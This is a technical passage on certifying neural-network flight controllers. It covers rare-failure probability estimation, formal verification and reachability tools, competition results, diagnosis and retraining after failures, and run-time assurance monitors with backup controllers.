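On three artificial problems, the estimates were within 1% of the known answers after 999 runs. With the same surrogate and test points chosen uniformly at random, the errors were 5% to 26%. Another test used a problem with two separate failure regions and only 90 runs. Using all three kinds of point gave an error of about 4%. Using only points on the boundary gave an error of 94%, because the program kept refining a boundary it had already found.

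The method would need changes for the commuter aeroplane, because a grid with 500 values for each of eight variables has about $4 \times 10^{21}$ points. The study also did not simulate whether missing the runway in a single image led to a bad landing.

| Study | System | Runs | Estimate | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Learned humanoid controller | 15,000 | Within a factor of 3 | About 1 in 110,000; checked with 20 million plain runs |
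| Moss and colleagues | Runway-detection network | 999 | 0.0058 | Unknown |
| Dietrich and colleagues | Quadrotor with a conventional controller | 1 million | At most 0.0138 | 0.0137, from 100 million plain runs |

The quadrotor had to stay within a band of heights, and failures were not rare. Plain sampling with the same number of runs gave a limit of 0.0143, so importance sampling gained little. Plain sampling also supplied the reference value in both cases that had one, which was possible only because failures were common enough. Checking an estimate near $10^{-9}$ this way would take the billions of runs that the method was meant to avoid.

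Durand and colleagues built a certification argument around the runway detector for Xwing, a company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft. They classed a missed runway as a major failure condition and set a limit of $10^{-4}$ on its probability per approach. They stopped the analysis after 33 rounds, when the estimated probability was 0.0058, 58 times the limit, to illustrate what an applicant could do next. One option was to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway. By 2023 Xwing was using this kind of analysis to supplement its FAA certification work.

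### Where the probabilities of the disturbances come from

All these methods need the density $p(x)$, which a computer cannot find by running the controller. Delecki and colleagues note that it usually comes from operational data or expert judgement. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends largely on this choice. They assumed standard deviations of 0.5 degrees for the glide slope and 1 nautical mile for the distance. Durand and colleagues give 0.3 degrees and 1.5 nautical miles for the same detector, yet arrive at the same estimate, 0.0058, with a tenth of the rounds. Different distributions would normally give different estimates, so an assessor would have to ask which one produced the figure.

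For rare failures, the tail of the distribution matters most, and that is where data are scarcest. Here is the gust example again, with failure above 5, under three models:

| Gust model | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 1 on every flight | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Standard deviation of 1.1 on every flight | $2.7 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Standard deviation of 1 on 999 flights in 1,000, and 2 on the other | $6.5 \times 10^{-6}$ |

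Making every gust 10% stronger raises the probability almost tenfold, but a few hundred recorded gusts would reveal that error. The third model raises the probability by a factor of 23 and is much harder to detect, because the overall standard deviation changes by less than 0.2%. Of 10,000 recorded gusts, only about ten would come from the rough flights, and probably none of those ten would exceed 4. The applicant's records would fit the first model well and contain almost no information about gusts above 5.

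Treating variables as independent can cause errors just as large. Suppose the commuter aeroplane flies slower than 72 m/s on one flight in 100 and meets a gust above 7.5 m/s on one in 10,000. If these events are independent, they coincide on one flight in a million. But aeroplanes fly slowly near the ground, and if the strong gusts occur there too, they could coincide on as many as one flight in 10,000.

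More simulations do not reduce either error, and the estimate's calculated error includes neither. The applicant can at least measure how much they matter. The outcome of a simulated flight does not depend on how probable its gusts were, so the program can recalculate the weights for another gust model without new simulations, provided that the existing runs include enough of the strong gusts that the new model makes more common. A regulator could then ask for the estimate under every gust model consistent with the recorded data and compare the highest estimate with the target.

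## Proving properties of a neural controller, and where proof stops

A probability of failure depends on how often the aircraft meets each gust, and nobody knows this well for the rarest gusts. A proof that no gust in a declared range can push the commuter aeroplane past 15 degrees holds however often each gust occurs. But the applicant has to prove this for infinitely many starting states and gusts, which no number of simulated flights can cover. Proof tools therefore compute with sets of states instead of single ones.

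### Bounding the output of a network

The simplest proofs concern the network without the aircraft. The applicant states a property of the form "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set". For the commuter aeroplane, the property might be that the controller never commands the nose up when the angle of attack is above 12 degrees. A program called a verifier then tries to prove the property or to find an input that breaks it.

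Take a network with one input, two ReLU neurons and one output:

$$y = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

Suppose the property is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. A verifier could proceed like this:

1. It bounds each neuron. Since $x$ lies between −1 and 1, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.
2. It adds the bounds, which puts $y$ between 0 and 2. This does not settle the property.
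3. It splits the input range at 0. If $x$ is positive, the second neuron outputs 0, so $y$ lies between 0 and 1. If $x$ is negative, the first neuron outputs 0, and $y$ again lies between 0 and 1.
4. Both halves satisfy the property, so the whole range does.

The true range of $y$ is 0 to 1. The first bound was twice as wide because interval arithmetic, the method in steps 1 and 2, treats the neurons as independent. It allows both neurons to output 1 at once, although one does so only when $x = 1$ and the other only when $x = -1$.

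A bound that is too wide is still safe to rely on because it contains every output the network can produce. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system as safe, and complete if it always returns either "safe" or "unsafe", given enough time. Interval arithmetic alone is sound but incomplete. Splitting can make it complete for ReLU networks, because once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function whose exact range is easy to compute.

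### From Reluplex to linear bounds

Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, the best-known early verifier, in 2017. It looks for a violation by writing the input limits, the network's sums and the opposite of the property as linear equations and inequalities, then solving them with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. At first it ignores the rule that links each ReLU neuron's input to its output. If the solution breaks this rule at some neuron, Reluplex repairs the values there. It splits the neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only when repeated repairs fail. In the example above, it would look for an $x$ with $y$ above 1.5 and find none in either case.

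Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to test ten properties of the prototype ACAS Xu networks. One was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved many of the properties and found inputs that violated others, but a single proof could take many hours. Julian and colleagues used its successor, Marabou, to mislead their taxiing network.

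Newer verifiers split less because their bounds are tighter. One of them, alpha,beta-CROWN, encloses each undecided neuron between two straight lines. If the neuron's sum $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

In the example, the upper lines for the two neurons are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. They add up to 1, so the verifier proves that $y$ is at most 1 without any splits. Each line depends on $x$, so the bounds keep the connection between the neurons, which intervals lose. The verifier adjusts the slopes $\alpha$ to tighten the bounds and uses a second set of parameters, $\beta$, to account for any splits. Most of the work runs in parallel on graphics processors. The verifier won VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verifying networks on their own, every year from 2021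 to 2024.

Each of these proofs covers a single output of the controller, so it doesn't establish how the controller and aircraft behave together over time. Even if the controller gives the correct output when the angle of attack reaches 12 degrees, the nose may already be rising too fast for that output to stop it in time.

### Computing every state the aircraft can reach

Reachability analysis, the forward method in the ACAS Xu studies, extends the proof to the closed loop. The program starts with a set of states and bounds the commands the network can give in those states. It then uses these bounds and the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every state the aircraft could be in one step later. It repeats this for as many steps as the requirement covers. If no set touches the forbidden region, no flight from the starting set can break the requirement in that time.

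Each computed set is usually a little larger than the true one, because the program needs a shape that it can store and calculate with, and these small errors compound. Suppose the aeroplane oscillates gently about its target height, and that its height error and climb rate, suitably scaled, move round a circle by 6 degrees per step. A square of starting states turns without growing and is back where it began after 60 steps. A program that stores only upright boxes must draw a new box round the turned square at every step, and each new box is wider than the last by a factor of $\cos 6^\circ + \sin 6^\circ$, or about 1.1. After one full oscillation, the computed box is nearly 300 times as wide as the true set. A box that large touches the forbidden region however well the controller flies, so the program can only report an inconclusive result.

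Better shapes slow this growth. A zonotope is a shape made by adding line segments, such as a regular hexagon. It can turn exactly with the motion, so the oscillation above would cause no error. Nonlinear motion still causes error, which tools reduce by using curved shapes or splitting the starting set into smaller pieces.

### The 2026 competition for closed loops

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the latest results of the yearly competition for closed loops with neural controllers. Four tools attempted 12 problems on the same hardware. CORA represents sets by a curved kind of zonotope. CROWN-Reach combines the line bounds of alpha,beta-CROWN with polynomial approximations of the physics. JuliaReach also uses polynomials for the physics, and zonotopes for the network. The fourth tool, immrax, did not report results on any of these four problems:

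| Problem | State variables | Network | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor climbs to a set height | 12 | Three layers of 64 neurons | 50 | Proved by CORA in 33 seconds and by CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach undecided |
| Airplane stays within limits on position and attitude | 12 | 12 inputs, 6 outputs | 20 | Three tools found a failure in 2 to 7 seconds |
| VerticalCAS, which advises climbs and descents | 3, plus the last advisory | Nine networks, each with five layers of 20 neurons | 10 | Each case proved or a failure found, in under half a second |
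| Spacecraft docking at a safe speed | 4 | Two layers of 256 neurons | 40 | CORA and JuliaReach both undecided |

In the VerticalCAS problem, an aircraft descends towards an intruder 129 to 133 feet below it. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, the system is safe at the two slowest of four descent rates and fails at the two fastest. If the pilot always chooses the permitted acceleration that brings the two aircraft closer together, the system is safe only at the slowest rate. Each result is firm, but covers only a four-foot range of heights and a single descent rate.

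The airplane model has a mass of 1 and no aerodynamics, and the network commands forces and moments directly. No network in the competition has more than a thousand neurons.

### A gliding drone with eleven neurons

Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, tried both kinds of proof on a more realistic flying machine. Their drone is a few centimetres across and imitates the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. It steers by shifting its centre of mass and is meant to glide down in a straight line. The controller has six inputs and only eleven hidden neurons, and it learned to copy a conventional controller.

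Kessler and colleagues first used Marabou on the network alone. One property was that the network commands the nose down whenever the drone is more than a certain distance above the line. For a network with ordinary training, the proof succeeded only for distances of at least 46. Adversarial training, which adds worst-case disturbances to the training examples, lowered that minimum to 30. The drone's horizontal positions in the training data spanned only about 41 in the same units, and Kessler and colleagues call such wide regions useless in practice. The minimum distances are probably this large partly because the property covers every combination of the six inputs within their ranges, including many that the drone would never meet in flight.

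They then used CORA on the closed loop, but the sets it computed grew until the program crashed. To get results, the team had to simplify the equations of motion, divide the starting set into pieces and advance the physics in steps of 0.01 seconds. Some computations still took more than eight hours. They proved that a drone whose controller had adversarial training is within 2 units of the line after 20 seconds. With ordinary training, the computed set was too wide to prove this.

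This proof covers a range of starting heights but only one starting value each for the drone's speed, attitude and horizontal position. When the team gave several variables a range at once, the sets exploded again. The model is also two-dimensional and omits turbulence. Kessler and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the large number of nonlinear terms in the physics, so a smaller network would not have helped much.

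### Proofs without a time limit

A reachability proof over 20 seconds does not cover what happens afterwards. Induction can prove that a requirement always holds by showing that it holds at the start and that, whenever it holds at one step, it also holds at the next.

For the commuter aeroplane, the second condition fails. An angle of attack of 14.9 degrees meets the 15-degree requirement, but if the nose is rising fast, the aeroplane violates it at the next step. A good controller might never let the aeroplane get into that state, because it would have started pushing the nose down earlier. $k$-induction rules out many such unreachable states by assuming that the requirement has held for $k$ consecutive steps and checking whether it must hold at the next one. However, the verifier then has to analyse $k$ copies of the network at once.

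Mandal, Amir and colleagues, in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, use a variant to prove progress in the spacecraft docking problem. Let $D$ be the spacecraft's distance from its target and $S$ its speed, each measured by adding the absolute values of the two components. They show that from every state in the region they checked, there is some $k$ for which

$$D_{t+k} < D_t - \varepsilon \quad\text{or}\quad S_{t+k} < S_t - \varepsilon .$$

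If the spacecraft never moved closer, its speed would keep falling by at least $\varepsilon$ until it was negative, which is impossible. So it must eventually move closer.

The original controller, with two layers of 256 neurons, failed this test. In one counterexample it flew steadily away from the target for many steps before turning round. The team changed the reward to favour a direct approach, cut the network to two layers of 20 neurons, and trained it from 5 metres away instead of 150. The proof then succeeded for positions within 25 metres in each direction and speeds up to 0.2 metres per second in each. The proof used 71 regions, with $k$ between 1 and 12. Each region took between 0.02 seconds and 72 minutes, and all of them together took just under four hours.

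The result proves that the spacecraft eventually comes closer, but not that it docks. For that, Mandal and colleagues would need a second proof that it then keeps approaching, which they leave to later work. The argument also assumes that the spacecraft stays in the region they checked. Their reachability analysis of the same problem failed. They divided the states into cells and computed which cells could lead to which, but they could not rule out loops and escape routes, even with smaller cells.

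### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

A certificate is a function $V$ that assigns a number to every state and makes a claim about all future steps easy to check. A Lyapunov function decreases as the system moves towards its goal. A barrier function has high values in the unsafe region, and its value never rises to those levels as the system moves. A single function can be both a Lyapunov function and a barrier function.

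Suppose the height-holding controller reduces any height error $e$ by a tenth at each step. The aeroplane starts with an error of at most 40 metres and must never reach 50. Take $V = |e|$ as the certificate. Since $V$ never rises, the error can't climb from 40 metres to 50, so the requirement always holds. Whenever the error is above 1 metre, $V$ falls by at least 0.1 metres per step, so the error must drop to 1 metre or less within 390 steps. From 40 metres, it actually takes 36. The certificate's limit is correct but loose, and deriving it doesn't require simulating the flight.

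For a neural controller, a simple formula rarely works, so researchers train a second network to serve as $V$. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) do this for the docking spacecraft. They train the controller and the certificate together, then use Marabou to search for a state that violates one of the conditions. If it finds one, they add nearby states to the training data and repeat both steps until Marabou proves that no such state exists.

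The controller has two layers of 20 neurons and the certificate two layers of 30. With a limit of 12 hours, ordinary certificates succeeded in only one trial, for spacecraft starting within 1 metre of the target in each direction. Fixing the certificate's values in the goal and unsafe regions beforehand extended the range to 3 metres. The team then chained several controllers, each with its own certificate, so that each controller brings the spacecraft to a region from which the next can take over. A chain of five covers 11 metres and took about 5.7 hours to produce, counting only the fastest of five trials at each stage.

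This proof covers both safety and eventual arrival, but its bound on arrival time is loose. The certificate has to fall by only $10^{-7}$ per step, so falling from 1 to 0 could take ten million steps. In simulation, networks of similar size docked in 50 to 60 steps.

Mobility Engineering Technology's *Creating and Verifying Stable AI-Controlled Systems in a Rigorous, Flexible Way* describes how researchers at MIT and elsewhere certified a controller for a simulated quadrotor that moves in two dimensions and uses lidar to measure distances with laser beams. During training they used adversarial examples that take little compute to find, and they then used alpha,beta-CROWN to prove that the drone settles into a stable hover. The proof includes the sensor, which earlier proofs usually left out. It does not cover gusts, which the team plans to study next.

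#### A controller that learns in flight

*Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Tiwari, 2010) applied certificates to a kind of controller that is harder to certify, the type NASA flew on its modified F-15. In this design, a conventional controller computes a command from a model of the undamaged aircraft, and a neural network adds a correction to compensate for damage.

Tiwari treats the network's changing weights as part of the aircraft's state. Like the roll, pitch and yaw rates, the weights change according to a known equation, so one set of equations describes both the network and the aircraft. An extra term of unknown form represents the damage. The method then searches for a certificate of a fixed form, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and for assumptions about the unknown quantities under which the certificate is valid. QEPCAD, an exact algebra program,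 solves the resulting problem.

The proof therefore applies only to damage that satisfies the assumptions, and to an undamaged aircraft modeled as linear with known coefficients. Tiwari also warns that the automated tools of the time sometimes failed on models with as few as five variables. But an assessor can check a certificate with independent software, without trusting the program that found it.

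### How much sensor noise a controller tolerates

Researchers have also used network verifiers to measure how wrong the sensors must be before a collision-avoidance network steers an aircraft into another. For ACAS Xu, the method works backwards from a given collision:

1. It lists the states one step earlier, one for each advisory that could have led to the collision.
2. For each of these states, it uses a network verifier to find the smallest change in the sensor readings that would make the network issue that advisory.
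3. It extends the path whose largest reading error so far is smallest, and repeats the first two steps from there.
4. It stops when a path reaches a state in which the aircraft are safely apart.

Every path the search has not finished already needs at least as much noise, so no smaller error can cause that collision, within the tolerance of the calculation. On the prototype ACAS Xu networks, the smallest error that led to any of the sampled collisions was 0.63% of each reading's range, or about 2.3 degrees for bearing. When only the bearing was wrong, a collision required an error of about 5 degrees.

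The guarantee applies to one collision state at a time, and a search over many states can miss the worst one. The researchers' search using Bayesian optimisation found 0.65% but missed the 0.63%. They also held both aircraft's speeds fixed, so the figure does not apply to the slow aircraft and fast intruders for which Bak and Tran found near-collisions with perfect sensors.

Such guarantees are useful for judging searches. For a network that balances a pole on a cart for 15 steps, the method found that a perturbation of at least 1.6% was needed to cause failure. An attack trained by reinforcement learning first succeeded at 1.65%. Two simpler attacks needed more than 13%, so a tester using only those would have overestimated the controller's tolerance by a factor of eight.

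### Where proof stops

#### Computational hardness

Sasaki and colleagues note that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. In the worst case, every known algorithm takes time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A network with $n$ undecided neurons can require checking $2^n$ cases.

Verification typically takes far less time than in the worst case, because good bounds settle most neurons without splitting them into cases. Suppose a verifier checks a thousand cases a second. It may need 12 days if its bounds leave 30 neurons undecided, but only 17 minutes if they leave 20. Tighter bounds can therefore make a verifier a thousand times faster on a practical network without improving the worst case.

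The training method can help even more. One competition problem, in which a robot drives round an obstacle, provides two networks of the same size. CORA took 412 seconds on the network with standard training and 2.3 seconds on the one trained to resist disturbances.

#### Errors that grow with time

The quadrotor proof covers 50 control steps. Another competition problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart, has 500 because the network acts 50 times a second for ten seconds. CROWN-Reach could not decide this problem. CORA could, in 227 seconds, but only after the team cut the range of each of the four starting variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original starting set. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the high frequency of the control steps causes the difficulty. The commuter aeroplane's controller also acts 50 times a second, so its 30-second flight has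 1,500 steps.

Tighter sets have pushed this limit back, and further progress is likely. k-induction and certificates avoid the limit because they examine only one step or a few at a time, but they require someone to find a quantity that always falls.

#### The number of states

When a set grows too large, tools split the starting region, and the number of pieces multiplies with each variable they split. CROWN-Reach split only four of the quadrotor's 12 variables but still needed 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only when the starting ranges of six variables were cut to a hundredth of their width. Covering the full region with pieces of that size would take $10^{12}$ pieces, or about 300,000 years at ten seconds each. CORA covered the full region in 33 seconds without such splitting, so the choice of tool can matter more than the speed of the computer.

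The problem statement also fixes some variables at a single starting value, so fewer of them vary than the total suggests. The quadrotor starts with its roll, pitch and yaw at exactly zero, and with no rotation. The gliding drone has five fixed starting values. Each proof covers infinitely many starting states, but a real aircraft would practically never be in any of them. An assessor should therefore look first at which variables have a range and how wide it is.

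#### Rounding in the flight computer

Jia and Rinard warned that rounding on a flight computer can invalidate a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. A network that adds 16,777,216 to its input and later subtracts it would return an input of 1 unchanged in exact arithmetic, but would return 0 on the computer.

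Ordinary networks don't contain such traps, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. If the angle of attack must stay below 15 degrees, a proof that it stays below 14 leaves ample room for these errors. The docking certificate is less secure because its value needs to fall by only $10^{-7}$ per step, less than the gap of $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ between neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above 1. The verifier also rounds. Gurobi, the solver behind Marabou in that study, by default accepts solutions that violate constraints by up to $10^{-6}$, ten times the required fall. The certificate may still be correct, but an assessor should ask for a larger fall or a check in exact arithmetic.

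This limit has known engineering solutions. Verifiers can round all bounds outwards, so the true value always lies between them, and applicants can demand a larger margin. Faster tools make both more practical.

#### Camera images

A proof about a landing controller that uses a camera needs a definition of the set of images the camera could take on an approach. As with enumeration, no equation defines that set. A verifier can prove that the controller's output hardly changes if each pixel of one particular image changes slightly. That proof doesn't cover fog, a wet runway or a lower sun, which change thousands of pixels by large amounts, or images from another airport.

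The lidar on the MIT quadrotor is easier to specify than a camera because its readings follow from the drone's position by simple geometry. For cameras, researchers have tried adding a second network that generates an image from the aircraft's position and verifying the two networks together. The proof covers only the images the generator produces, so the applicant has to argue separately that these include what a real camera would record. A faster verifier could handle a larger generator, but the applicant would still have to make that argument.

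#### The model behind the proof

A proof applies only to the equations that the verifier received. In one competition problem, a network must bring a pendulum into a permitted range of angles within half a second and keep it there. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that it does, but the same network failed with immrax. No tool made a mistake. The results differ because the first three tools model the network as updating its command every 0.05 seconds and holding it in between, as the problem specifies, whereas immrax models it as responding continuously.

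For an aircraft, the equations also have to include the aerodynamics, the sensor delays and the gusts. A verifier would have missed the turning error in van Hamersveld and colleagues' simulator, just as a search did. Giving each uncertain coefficient a range, as clearance engineers do, makes the sets of possible states grow faster. A faster verifier could handle wider ranges, but it could not show that they are wide enough to include the true values.

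### What has changed since 2024

The competition has used the same 12 problems since 2024, which makes progress easy to follow. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) found results similar to the year before, with slightly shorter times for two of the five tools. In 2026 the four returning tools solved essentially the same cases again. JuliaReach became much faster, cutting one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. No tool solved the docking problem in any of the three years.

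Mandal and colleagues proved docking for a different controller, which was far smaller and started much closer to its target. Both their certificates and their k-induction proof depended on training a controller that suited the verifier. Training also mattered for the robot that drives round an obstacle. Better training made its proof about 180 times faster in CORA, a far larger gain than the competition tools have made in a year. An applicant who wants a proof should therefore choose the network's size, neuron type and reward with the verifier in mind before training begins. If the controller is already finished and has several hundred neurons, and the problem has eight uncertain variables and 1,500 control steps, the applicant will probably have to rely on search.

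## What to do with a failure once it is found

The search on the commuter aeroplane found one failure case, in slow flight at full mass. The learned controller overshoots to an angle of attack of 9.3 degrees, and a well-timed gust then pushes the angle to 15.8 degrees, past the 15-degree limit. Before changing the controller, the applicant's engineers need to know whether this would happen to the real aeroplane, what causes it and how much it matters.

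### From a failed run to a cause

A sensible order of work is this:

1. **Reproduce the failure.** The engineers repeat the run with the same weights, simulator version and random seeds, then with the flight software, which rounds differently. A margin of −0.8 degrees should survive the change, but one of −0.001 may not.
2. **Look for a simulator fault.** They halve the simulator's time step and check that the peak stays near 15.8 degrees. Their flight data end at 13 degrees, so they cannot confirm the peak itself. But the overshoot to 9.3 degrees happens without any gust, so a test pilot can fly it safely and they can compare the two curves. If the simulator is wrong, they correct it and repeat the whole search, because the same fault may have hidden real failures.
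3. **Shrink the failure to its cause.** They move one variable at a time to a harmless value. Suppose the aeroplane still fails with the altitude, pitch rate and centre of gravity in the middle of their ranges. Those three are then irrelevant. In a long wind record, they can set half of the values to zero, keep the half that still causes the failure, and repeat.
4. **Group it with similar failures.** Two failures belong together if the same correction removes both, even if their starting states are far apart. The thousands of failures in the trajectory predictor would shrink to a few groups this way.
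5. **Rate its severity and likelihood.**
6. **Choose a remedy**, then search again.

Shrinking the commuter aeroplane's failure changes the diagnosis. The gust triggers the failure, but the flaw is that the controller overshoots the 6.5 degrees the aeroplane needs to hold its height by almost 3 degrees.

The severity depends on height, since a stall at 3,000 metres leaves far more room to recover than one at 500. The earlier estimate of the likelihood was at most one 30-second flight in 100 million, assuming one flight in 10,000 meets a gust above 7.5 m/s. That is about $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ per flight hour, which is rare enough for a major failure condition but twelve times too frequent for a hazardous one. Even if the figure were lower, developers would still have to correct the flaw, because it looks like a development error. The likelihood mainly helps the engineers decide which failure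 to work on first.

Some causes of failure have a specific repair. Bak and Tran suspected that one ACAS Xu failure came from a bearing that jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) avoids such jumps by giving its ship-steering network the sine and cosine of every angle. An overshoot that comes from thousands of weights has no equally obvious repair, so only three general remedies remain.

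| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | What to search afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The weights | Other behaviour may get worse | The whole domain |
| Narrowing the domain | Where the controller may operate | Lost speeds, loads or weather | The new edges of the domain |
| Run-time assurance | Which controller flies near a limit | Extra trusted equipment, needless interventions | The monitor, switch and backup in the closed loop |

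### Retraining on failure cases

Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so a rare failure has little effect on training. Retraining makes the failure common in the training flights. A program searches the current controller for failures, adds them to the training scenarios, trains the controller for a while, and then searches again. If a failure that occurs in one random flight in 160,000 makes up a tenth of the training flights, its influence rises 16,000-fold. The drawback is that the controller learns to fly as if badly timed gusts were normal.

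Müller and colleagues measured both effects on ships. Their network steers a vessel towards a goal and must give way to another vessel when it crosses the other's path, meets it head-on or overtakes it. The search varies how the other vessel moves, but that vessel must obey its own traffic rules, so that the network is to blame for any violation. New scenarios go into a pool and displace the oldest ones, and the network trains on random draws from the pool. The team tried three optimisers for the search and compared the results with training on random encounters. They then tested every version on 10,000 random encounters:

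| | Random training | Training on failure cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 75.1% | 44–47% |
| A give-way rule applied | 21% | 33–38% |
| Obeyed the rule when it applied | 78.3% | 89–90% |
| Obeyed the rule, or no rule applied | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |

Retraining roughly halved violations in situations where a rule applied. But the retrained ships got into those situations more often, so the share of all encounters that included a violation fell only from 4.3% to about 3.5%. The ships also reached their goal far less often, though part of that drop may come from the training settings, which the team had tuned for random training and then reused. Still, a flight controller with the same trade-off would stay within the limit on angle of attack but fail to hold its altitude, so engineers have to check every requirement after retraining, including those that the failure did not involve.

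On a harder set of 10,000 encounters, drawn from the pools that had built up during training, the retrained networks obeyed the rule in between 72% and 73% of the cases where it applied, up from 36%. That is a large gain, but they had been trained on exactly this type of scenario and still broke the rule more than a quarter of the time.

An alternative is to train the searcher along with the controller. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) does this in simulation for a 4.9 kg aeroplane that follows a curved path in strong wind. A second network, the adversary, changes the six aerodynamic coefficients during the flight, within limits on size and rate taken from flight data. Its reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed. The two networks train in turn, each held fixed while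 the other learns.

They trained four controllers in each of four ways and flew each controller 1,000 times. "Random" means that the coefficients varied randomly within the same limits.

| Training | Average path error | Average of the largest error in each flight |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 100 rounds | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Random, 500 rounds | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Adversary, 100 rounds | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
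| Adversary, 500 rounds | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

Training against the adversary helped most with the largest errors. After 500 rounds, the controllers trained this way rarely strayed more than 15 metres, while all the other groups occasionally reached 25. The difference was also larger than the chance variation between training runs, since the worst of the four controllers in the best group had a smaller average largest error than any controller trained at random. But after only 100 rounds, training against the adversary gave the worst results. Marquis and colleagues think those controllers had not yet converged. An applicant who stops adversarial training early could end up with a worse controller than before.

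#### Searching the new controller

Evidence about the old controller does not carry over to the retrained one. Correcting an overshoot at 70 m/s may create one at 90 m/s. The old failure cases make good regression tests, but passing them shows only that the new controller handles those cases.

The searcher used in training is also a poor test of the retrained controller. If it always uses two-second gusts, the controller can learn to push the nose down for two seconds after any sudden rise. The searcher will then find no failures, even though two short gusts in a row might still cause a stall. On the pole-balancing network described earlier, simple attacks overestimated the controller's tolerance by a factor of eight, so a team that retrained it until those attacks no longer worked would know very little about how it would handle a stronger one.

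Marquis and colleagues tested their controllers with an adversary trained against a separate, conventional controller, rather than the adversary used in training. This made the comparison fair because the adversary favoured none of the networks. But it had learned the conventional controller's weaknesses, so it probably missed some that are specific to the networks. For certification, the applicant would need a new searcher that attacks the final, frozen network, preferably using a different method and a different description of the gusts.

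If the engineers retrain the controller on failures found by the independent searcher, that searcher becomes a training searcher and is no longer independent, so the next version of the controller needs a new independent searcher.

### Narrowing the operating domain

The commuter aeroplane fails only below 72 m/s. The applicant could therefore keep the controller unchanged and raise the minimum airspeed from 70 to 75 m/s, which leaves a margin of 3 m/s for gusts and sensor errors. Clearance engineers did much the same when a grid test failed.

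It is easy to underestimate how much a speed restriction limits an aircraft's usefulness. The energy that the brakes must absorb after landing grows with the square of the speed, so touching down at 75 m/s instead of 70 adds about 15%. The landing run grows in roughly the same proportion, which would make some runways too short. A severe enough restriction would leave the aircraft unable to do its job. Bak and Tran's proof for the rounded ACAS Xu networks covers cases in which the aircraft carrying the system flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, or about 590 to 710 knots, and few unmanned aircraft fly that fast.

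The restriction also has to concern something the crew or the aircraft can control, such as airspeed or mass. A rule against gusts 1.5 seconds into a manoeuvre is useless because they cannot control when a gust arrives, and a rule against gusts above 7.5 m/s is only as reliable as the weather forecast.

Something must then keep the aeroplane inside the new domain. A minimum speed in the flight manual relies on the pilot to observe it. An automatic throttle can hold the speed above 75 m/s, but it becomes part of the safety argument and needs a matching assurance level. The applicant could also have a conventional controller fly whenever the speed is below 75 m/s. A gust from behind can still take the aeroplane from 76 m/s to 71 m/s in a moment, so the new search has to start inside the domain and include disturbances that push the aeroplane out of it.

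### Run-time assurance

A safeguard that acts in flight changes neither the network nor its domain. It consists of a monitor that compares the aircraft's state with a limit, a switching rule that determines when the learned controller must give up control, and a backup controller that takes over and is simple enough to verify by conventional means. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) cites the Simplex architecture, an established design in which a verified backup overrides unsafe actions.

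ASTM International's standard practice F3269 describes this arrangement for aircraft. The first version, published in 2017, covered uncrewed aircraft. The developer places a "complex function", which can be a neural network, inside a boundary that trusted components enforce. The monitor, switch and backup then need the rigour the hazard requires, while the complex function can have less. In Europe, the applicant would also have to work out how this fits with EASA's ban on lowering assurance levels within the AI constituent.

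#### The latest safe moment to switch

The monitor should not switch as soon as the learned controller does something unusual, or the learned controller would hardly ever fly. It should wait as long as the backup can still rescue the aircraft. Let $\rho_B(x)$ be the smallest margin that would occur if the backup took over in state $x$ and met the worst gusts in the declared range. With $F$ as one step under the learned controller and $w$ as the disturbance in that step, the monitor switches when

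$$\min_{w}\; \rho_B\big(F(x,w)\big) < m ,$$

where $m$ is an allowance for errors in the sensors and the model. The rule looks one step ahead because the monitor cannot act between checks.

Height gives the simplest case. If the aeroplane sinks at speed $v$, the backup needs a time $\tau$ to take effect and then accelerates the aeroplane upwards at $a$, the height lost is

$$h = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

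At a sink rate of 20 m/s, with a delay of half a second and an upward acceleration of 5 m/s², the aeroplane loses 50 metres before it stops descending. With an allowance of 15 metres for errors in altitude and terrain data, the monitor has to switch controllers at 65 metres above the ground. If its rule left out the delay, it would switch 10 metres too low. On a normal approach, the sink rate is about 3.7 m/s and the monitor would switch at about 18 metres, interrupting every landing. The applicant therefore has to turn the monitor off for landing or give it a different rule, and either choice reduces protection near the ground, where mistakes are most dangerous.

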